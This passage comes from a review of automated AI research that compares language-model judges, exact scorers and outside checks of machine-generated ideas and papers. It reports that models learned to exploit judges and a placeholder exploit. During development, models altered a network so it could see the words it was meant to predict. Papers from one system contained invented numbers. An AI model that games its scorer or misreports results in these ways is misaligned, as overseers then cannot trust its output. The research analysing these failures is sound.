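| One call | 85% | 49% |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 100% | 30% |

The perfect score may overstate how reliable the final judge is. The published accuracy and recall imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were real matches and that the judge accepted only about 17. A judge that is wrong about 16% of the ideas it accepts would still have about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes in 17 acceptances. The researchers also used the same examples to choose the judge's design, so it may do worse on new ones.

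The drawback was that 70% of the good ideas received no reward. Salimi and colleagues accept this because a false reward teaches the model an exploit, while a missed reward only fails to reinforce a good idea. In a later test on 30 open questions, experts rated the trained model's ideas higher than the untrained model's for novelty (3.43 against 2.83 out of 5) but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). The trained model picked the best of ten attempts at each question, so some of the gain may come from selection.

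### Wrong answers that judges accept

A placeholder is easy to spot once someone reads it, but exploitation can also look like an ordinary mistake. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge their own answers without an answer key. Training then favoured the answers they accepted. The models had to answer without working through the problem first, which kept their accuracy low. A separate program checked the answers against the correct ones, but its results were not used in training.

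For a model with 4 billion parameters, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers:

acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

With an accuracy of 21% before training, the gap could be at most 79 points, and it was about 74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points. Exploitation can therefore produce the largest gap on tasks that a model usually gets wrong, which probably include most attempts at original research.

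Zhou tried several repairs on the trained model's wrong answers. Some of these tests used all 1,319 problems and others a subset of 128:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| The original model | 91% |
| A larger model from the same family | 77% |
| The original model, told to recompute the answer | 72% |
| Three models from different families, all of which must accept | 55% |
| The original model, which must write its own answer first | 1.2% |
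| The original model, which solves the problem without seeing the answer | about 1% |

The 55% comes from the most favourable of three training runs, which averaged 65%. Adding judges helped little because the same wrong answers looked plausible to all of them. When Zhou trained a model against all three judges at once, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, not used in the training, accepted 85%, up from 56%.

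Having the judge write its own answer first works because it then accepts a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers if its answer is independent of the one it is judging. When Zhou used the judge's independent solution as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the exploitation, but the model's accuracy at mathematics didn't rise.

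Having the judge write its own solution first only helps if the judge can solve the problem. On a programming test, the smallest judge got slightly worse when it did this, because most of its solutions were wrong. The problem also needs a single answer that a program can match. A judge asked whether an idea is interesting has no such answer to write down first, and Zhou leaves that case to future work.

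Exploiting a judge doesn't require training. Zhou also had a judge pick its favourite from up to 16 programs that a model had written for the same problem. With one candidate, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points above the share of programs that passed their tests. With 16 candidates, the gap was 59 points, although the share that passed had only risen from 27% to 29%. A search that keeps whatever its judge rates highest repeats this kind of selection many times.

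### Running the experiment instead

Some research ideas can be tested automatically, which removes the need for a judge of quality. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a model's written ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns the scores. They used it to look for improvements to a method for training a small language model to solve mathematics problems, and for ways to reach a given level of text prediction in less training time.

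An evolutionary search with these scores found large improvements within ten rounds:

| | Mathematics accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting method | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best found by the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for mathematics came from a student in a Stanford course, and the one for training time came from a public competition. In a direct comparison on training time, the search also beat the same number of independent ideas. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all from 2025. Opus kept improving as the search went on, while the other two levelled off early.

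Scoring each idea for faster training took 25 minutes on eight GPUs, so scoring 800 ideas would take about 2,700 GPU-hours if every experiment ran to the end. A judge could read 800 ideas with a tiny fraction of that compute.

Si and colleagues also used the scores to train a model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas. This required up to 1,024 GPUs at once. The average accuracy of its mathematics ideas rose from 25% to 34%, but the best idea in each round didn't improve. On the training-time problem, two standard adjustments accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. These were easy to implement and reliably earned some reward, whereas a failed experiment earned zero.

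The homogenization described in earlier sections can therefore happen without a language-model judge. An exact scorer prevents a bad idea from passing as a good one, but it doesn't reward variety unless variety is part of the score. The researchers briefly tried penalizing similar ideas and saw no clear benefit.

The scorer also needed protection, because during development models several times altered the network so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers then fixed the evaluation settings and made the network predict one word at a time. In the mathematics task, they put the evaluation code where the system couldn't change it. They didn't test whether the winning ideas also work on larger models or other data.

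### Combining a judge with an exact scorer

An exact scorer can establish that a claim is true, but someone still has to decide whether it is interesting, so many systems will need both. Suppose a search produces 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true, and the judge accepts 70% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. These are the results of three ways to combine the two:

| Design | Exact checks | True claims kept | False claims kept |
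|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then check what it accepts | 380 | 140 | 0 |
| Check everything, then judge what is true | 1,000 | 140 | 0 |
| Judge everything, check a sample of 50 | 50 | 140 | about 240 |

If the judge's verdicts don't depend on the order, judging first and checking first keep the same claims. Judging first saves 620 checks, but nobody learns that 60 of the rejected claims were true. Checking first identifies those 60, so a researcher can reread them or give them to a different judge.

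Putting the **judge first** makes sense when experiments are expensive. The judge should be lenient, because a bad idea it accepts only wastes a check, while a good idea it rejects never gets checked. The final judge in *Debate as Reward* rejected 70% of the good ideas, so it would be a bad choice here. Its strictness made sense only because nothing checked the ideas it accepted.

In the draft-and-select procedure, each draft contained about 22 true claims and the selection kept about eight, so it lost about 14 true claims to avoid 20 checks. The rejections may also be arbitrary, since Sternlicht and colleagues found that a judge's verdict can depend on the wording of its prompt. Judges may also accept claims that aren't new, since Schopf and Färber found that they tend to look for some novelty even where there is none. An exact check won't correct that error, because a copy of a true claim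 is also true.

**Check first** suits quick checks such as table lookups. The judge can't let a false claim through, but it still decides which truths are interesting, and a search may learn to produce trivial truths that the judge overrates. The check can also reject good candidates. The claim about connection 2 failed by 0.07 points, and in Si and colleagues' system an idea scored zero if its code didn't run. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own mathematics ideas, the code ran for 84% of them, but for only 42% when GPT-5 wrote it. So half of a set of ideas could fail for reasons unrelated to their merit.

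**A periodic audit** requires the fewest resources of the three designs, but it is the only one that lets false claims into the archive. In the example, a sample of 50 accepted claims would contain about 18 true ones, for an estimated precision of 37%, give or take 13 points. This estimate is precise enough to detect a collapse like the ones Yang and Shi measured, but not a decline of a few points.

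The timing of audits also matters, because the placeholder exploit went from rare to nearly universal in about five passes through the data. An audit just before it began would have found nothing wrong, and the next might have come after the model had stopped proposing ideas. A sudden rise in the judge's ratings is a good reason for an extra audit.

The sample should include some rejected claims, since checking only accepted ones can't show whether the judge is rejecting true ones. Zhou also kept the audit's results out of training. If developers use audit results to decide which version of a system to keep, they are optimizing for the audit too, and will need new checks to measure the chosen version's quality.

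## What outsiders have confirmed

Most research has no table of answers to look up. A search steered by a model's judgment can score well on that judgment without finding anything, so its results mean more when someone or something outside the search confirms them. Such evidence comes in several grades:

| Evidence | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | A specialist reads an idea or result and rates it | Whether the idea works |
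| Peer review | Reviewers read a full paper and recommend accepting or rejecting it | Errors in code and data, which reviewers seldom inspect |
| Held-out data | Researchers score the result on data that didn't steer the search | Whether the finding was already known |
| Laboratory test | An experiment produces new data | Whether the finding is new, and whether it holds outside the laboratory |
| Use by others | People with no stake in the system build on the result | Errors that everyone who uses the result shares |

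Confirming a result also doesn't confirm the judge that selected it. Suppose a model ranks 40 ideas, a researcher picks three of the top ten, and one works. That success is no evidence for the ranking unless someone also tests ideas that the model ranked low. AutoDiscovery's survey compared four rewards in this way, but only using expert opinion.

### The AI Scientist's ratings of its own ideas

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe a system that takes machine-learning research from an idea to a finished paper. They built it at Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, and several universities. People supply the code for a small experiment and one or two seed ideas, and the system does the rest:

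1. A language model adds ideas to an archive, with the earlier ideas in its prompt. It rates each new idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty.
2. The model searches the scientific literature and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
3. A coding assistant runs the experiments, and the model writes the paper.
4. An automated reviewer, also a language model, scores the paper and accepts or rejects it.

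The model's ratings were generous. It rated one idea, a two-branch network for removing noise from data, 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty. The automated reviewer then rejected the resulting paper with a score of 5, while accepted papers average about 6. Lu and colleagues themselves cite this idea as an example of models overrating their own proposals. The literature search also removed few ideas. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 146 of 154 passed as novel.

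In principle the search is open-ended, because reviews of finished papers go into the archive and inform later ideas. But in the 2024 experiments, the researchers generated ideas without waiting for the reviews so that they could run more work in parallel. They noticed no drop in average review scores, so there is no sign that the reviews helped the search. The system also tended to produce very similar ideas across runs, even with different models.

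### How good is the automated reviewer?

The researchers tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022. It accepted 61% of the papers the conference had accepted and rejected 69% of those the conference had rejected. The average of these two figures, called balanced accuracy, is 65%. The figure for human reviewers is 66%, from an experiment in which another conference had two committees review the same papers.

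The automated reviewer's scores correlated at 0.18 with the average human score, while two individual human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.14. Lu and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer agrees with the average reviewer more closely than human reviewers agree with each other. But, as in the *IdeaScientist* comparison, an average score is easier to match than one person's score. If each paper had two human reviewers, a correlation of 0.18 with their average would correspond to about 0.14 with either one, which is no higher than the correlation between two people.

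*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested a later version of the automated reviewer on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Balanced accuracy was 66%, close to the earlier 65%, but the errors had shifted. The reviewer now accepted 83% of the papers the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected, whereas human reviewers wrongly accepted only 17%. At the acceptance rate in the test set, the conference had rejected more than two in five of the papers that the automated reviewer accepted.

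The same article reports that the system's papers score higher when it uses newer models or runs more experiments. Those scores come from the automated reviewer, so they aren't outside evidence of better science.

### What auditors found

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the first version independently. They gave it a simple program for recommending films and asked for ways to reduce the program's energy use. The system labelled all 12 ideas novel, including the two seed ideas they had supplied, which they knew weren't new. One of the ten ideas it generated was micro-batching, an established training technique.

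The auditors also found that only the yes-or-no novelty label affected what the system did next. The interestingness and feasibility scores had no apparent effect, so the system's own ratings of interestingness do not explain its results.

Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper claimed an energy saving because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had risen. The audit covered one topic and one dataset with GPT-4o, so the failure rates may not apply elsewhere.

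The automated reviewer rejected all seven papers but missed their most serious faults. Beel and colleagues also gave it ten human-written papers, half of which a conference had accepted. It accepted only one, which the conference had rejected. The threshold for acceptance may explain why this looks much worse than the published balanced accuracy of 65%. When Lu and colleagues used the reviewer's own accept-or-reject decisions, it turned down 76% of accepted papers. They reached 65% by instead accepting every paper that scored at least 6.

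Experts can also miss borrowed ideas if they aren't asked to look for them. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 model-written research documents, rather than to rate the documents' novelty. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased or borrowed significantly from existing work without acknowledging it.

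*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) proposes checking novelty claim by claim, because even highly original papers aren't new in every contribution, and a known technique can still support a new claim, for example about how it behaves in a recommendation program.

### One workshop paper out of three

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the system that writes its own starting code and explores experiments as a tree. A language model picks which experiments to build on, based on their results, how training progressed and the quality of the plots. With the organizers' consent, the team submitted three papers the system had written to an ICLR workshop on negative and unexpected results. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones.

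One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two fell short. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), and the expected number of acceptances would be 2.1. One acceptance in three therefore shows that the system can produce a passable workshop paper, but not that its papers match the average submission.

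People did much of the selecting. The system generated about 40 ideas, and the researchers chose three for their fit with the workshop and their potential interest. They ran each idea several times and submitted the best manuscript for each. Yamada and colleagues argue that the selection didn't affect the content, since the same papers would have existed without it, along with many others. This is true of the writing, but a search also has to find its good results among the bad ones, and here people did that. The model deserves credit for proposing the ideas and choosing among experiments, although three submissions can't show whether its choices were better than random ones.

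The accepted paper tested a penalty meant to help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the penalty didn't help. The researchers inspected the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. The overlap could have hidden a real benefit, since a network can do well on repeated examples without learning to generalize. They also found that the description of the penalty could mislead readers about which part of the network it acted on, and one published review described the wrong part.

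Reviewers would have struggled to find the overlap from the paper alone. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how much access to logs and code helps a language model detect four kinds of fault in automated research. Given only the paper, the model detected leaks between training and test data with 45.5% accuracy, slightly worse than chance. With the logs and code as well, its accuracy was 80%.

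The *Nature* article was also peer-reviewed, but its reviewers assessed an account of the system, so their approval doesn't show that the generated papers are sound. The team itself judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, likewise concludes that autonomous systems don't yet consistently reach the standard of major conferences and journals.

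### Ideas before and after execution

The workshop test covered three papers. A larger test followed up on an earlier study, in which experts had rated research ideas from a system that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from people. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of these ideas, 24 from the model and 19 from people, to 43 researchers. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

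These are the average ratings, from 1 to 10:

| | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The model's ideas lost between 1.05 and 1.98 points. The human ideas barely changed except in the overall rating, which fell by 0.63. The model's ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with 43 projects.

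Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would deserve publication if the experiments succeeded. After execution, reviewers could see the results, along with missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. They had also given some of the model's ideas credit for plans that proved impractical, such as recruiting native speakers of several languages to judge the output. The researchers replaced human evaluation with automatic scoring in six of the model's projects, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

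The people who carried out the model's ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for the other group, and the shorter time may have lowered the scores a little. Reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and their papers about equally faithful to the original ideas, so careless work is unlikely to explain the gap. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the model dates from 2024, so the drop might be smaller with a newer model or in another field.

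Human experts rated the ideas before execution, so the study exposes a weakness in expert opinion as well as in the model's ideas. For most measures, an idea's rating before execution was only weakly related to its rating afterwards. Among the model's ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. A judge trained to imitate the first set of ratings would learn to pick ideas that sound good. This is a reason to use the results of execution as the reward where experiments are cheap enough.

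### The AI co-scientist's laboratory tests

Biology offers stronger evidence than a second round of reviews, because a laboratory can test a hypothesis directly. Google's AI co-scientist is a group of language-model agents that propose, debate, rank and revise hypotheses for researchers. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HypoEvolve*, describe its ranking as a tournament with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Before each comparison, the ratings of hypotheses A and B give the expected result:

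expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

If hypothesis A has 1400 points and hypothesis B has 1200, A should win about 76% of the time. A win for B is less expected, so it moves more points than a win for A. A language model picks the winners, so a high rating means only that the model tends to prefer that hypothesis.

Google's researchers and their partners tested the system's proposals in three areas. For acute myeloid leukaemia, specialists chose drugs from its suggestions, and several slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in culture. For liver fibrosis, drugs aimed at targets it had proposed reduced signs of scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. In the third test, they asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question that a team at Imperial College London had answered but not yet published. The system's top-ranked hypothesis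 matched the team's finding that this DNA uses tails from different viruses.

The novelty of these findings is disputed. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the system had received a 2023 paper by the Imperial team that already described how this DNA takes tails from viruses. The system still had to make the last step, but that step was much shorter than early accounts suggested. An outside researcher also told the magazine that the fibrosis drugs were already known to reduce scarring.

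The laboratory results are good evidence that the drugs have these effects in cells and tissue, but weaker evidence that the tournament ranks ideas well. Specialists helped choose the leukaemia drugs, so their knowledge accounts for part of that success. The bacterial question is the clearest success for the ranking, but it is one case, and people had chosen the question. Si and colleagues note that projects like this one carry out too few ideas to support statistical conclusions about how good a model's ideas are.

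### HypoEvolve and data kept out of the search

Liu and colleagues built HypoEvolve to make such comparisons possible. It chooses from a list of 61 existing drugs to propose treatments for 34 types of cancer. Each run starts with six hypotheses and produces six more by combining or altering them. A language model compares the hypotheses in pairs, and a formula turns its judgments into a fitness score for each one. No experimental data goes into the score. The program keeps the best six of the 12, repeats this for three generations, and returns the hypothesis with the highest fitness.

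After the search, the researchers scored each chosen drug on two public databases. DepMap records how badly cancer cells do when scientists disable a particular gene. For each gene a drug targets, selectivity is:

typical dependence on the gene in this cancer − typical dependence across all cancers

The drug's score is its highest selectivity for any target. The subtraction is needed because some genes matter to nearly every cancer. Without it, answering "thalidomide" every time would have tied for first place in 30 of 31 cancer types. The second database, Open Targets, scores the evidence that links a drug's targets to a disease.

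| Method | DepMap selectivity | Open Targets association | Model calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis, no selection | 0.039 | 0.163 | 1 |
| Judge picks from 15 hypotheses | 0.036 | 0.175 | 227 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 0.115 | 0.329 | 31 |
| HypoEvolve | 0.171 | 0.426 | 206 |

Tree of Thoughts develops several lines of reasoning and keeps the most promising. In the second row, having a judge choose from 15 hypotheses was hardly better than taking the first one offered. An imitation of the co-scientist's tournament did no better, despite using 288 calls. The imitation ran on a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, with 15 hypotheses, so it isn't a fair test of Google's system.

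The best evidence about HypoEvolve's judge comes from an experiment that changed only how the program picked parents. In one version, it drew two hypotheses at random and used the fitter one. In the other, it picked parents entirely at random. The judge still decided which hypotheses survived and which became the final answer. These are the gains from using fitness:

| | DepMap selectivity | p-value | Open Targets association | p-value |
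|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.156 | 0.0017 |
| Average hypothesis | 0.075 | 0.0008 | 0.128 | 0.000001 |
| Best hypothesis in the population | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.93 |

Choosing parents by the judge's preferences clearly improved the typical hypothesis. But the best hypothesis in the final population was about as good when parents were chosen at random, and the gain for the final answer was significant on only one database. The final answer improved more than the best hypothesis did, though the two gains would have been equal if the judge had always picked the best hypothesis. This suggests that the judge often picked a weaker one, and so benefited from having fewer weak ones to choose from.

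Neither outside database entered the fitness score, but the data were only partly independent of the search. The judge's instructions specified a drug that acts on something this cancer depends on more than others do, which is close to a description of DepMap selectivity. Both databases are public, and the program also searched the literature, so many of the answers may already have been available to the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prior exposure may have contributed.

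The scores also don't measure novelty. Two of the answers with the highest possible score are imatinib for chronic myelogenous leukaemia and vemurafenib for melanoma, which are established treatments. In melanoma, HypoEvolve's leading answer changed from trametinib, another established treatment, to vemurafenib, which improved the score but wasn't a discovery.

Open Targets also turned out to be easy to score well on. The researchers chose one drug using seven of the cancers, then gave it as the answer for the other 27. This constant answer scored 0.483, compared with 0.429 for HypoEvolve. On DepMap, HypoEvolve beat the constant answer by 0.092, so it matched drugs to particular cancers to some extent. The gain from fitness-guided selection is therefore more convincing on Open Targets, which is the weaker measure.

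Finally, the researchers compared the judge with an exact check, using the databases to pick the best of six single hypotheses for each cancer. HypoEvolve's lead on DepMap shrank to 0.032, which wasn't significant, but it still led by 0.120 on Open Targets. The six hypotheses cost about 2 cents in model calls, compared with 56 cents for a HypoEvolve run. Where such data exist, using them to choose among cheap guesses can replace much of the judging.

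### Proofs of questions that people had posed

The mathematical proofs that AI found in 2026 have much firmer confirmation. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lean checks every step, so the confirmation doesn't depend on whether a reviewer found the proof persuasive.

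But no model had to decide that the question was interesting, because Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859 and mathematicians had treated it as important ever since. The model did have to judge which approaches and intermediate results to pursue, though Alpöge guided the approach until near the end. People chose the problem, Claude and Alpöge found the proof together, and the checker confirmed that it was correct.

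An exact check of a proof doesn't show how valuable the proof is, either. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding.
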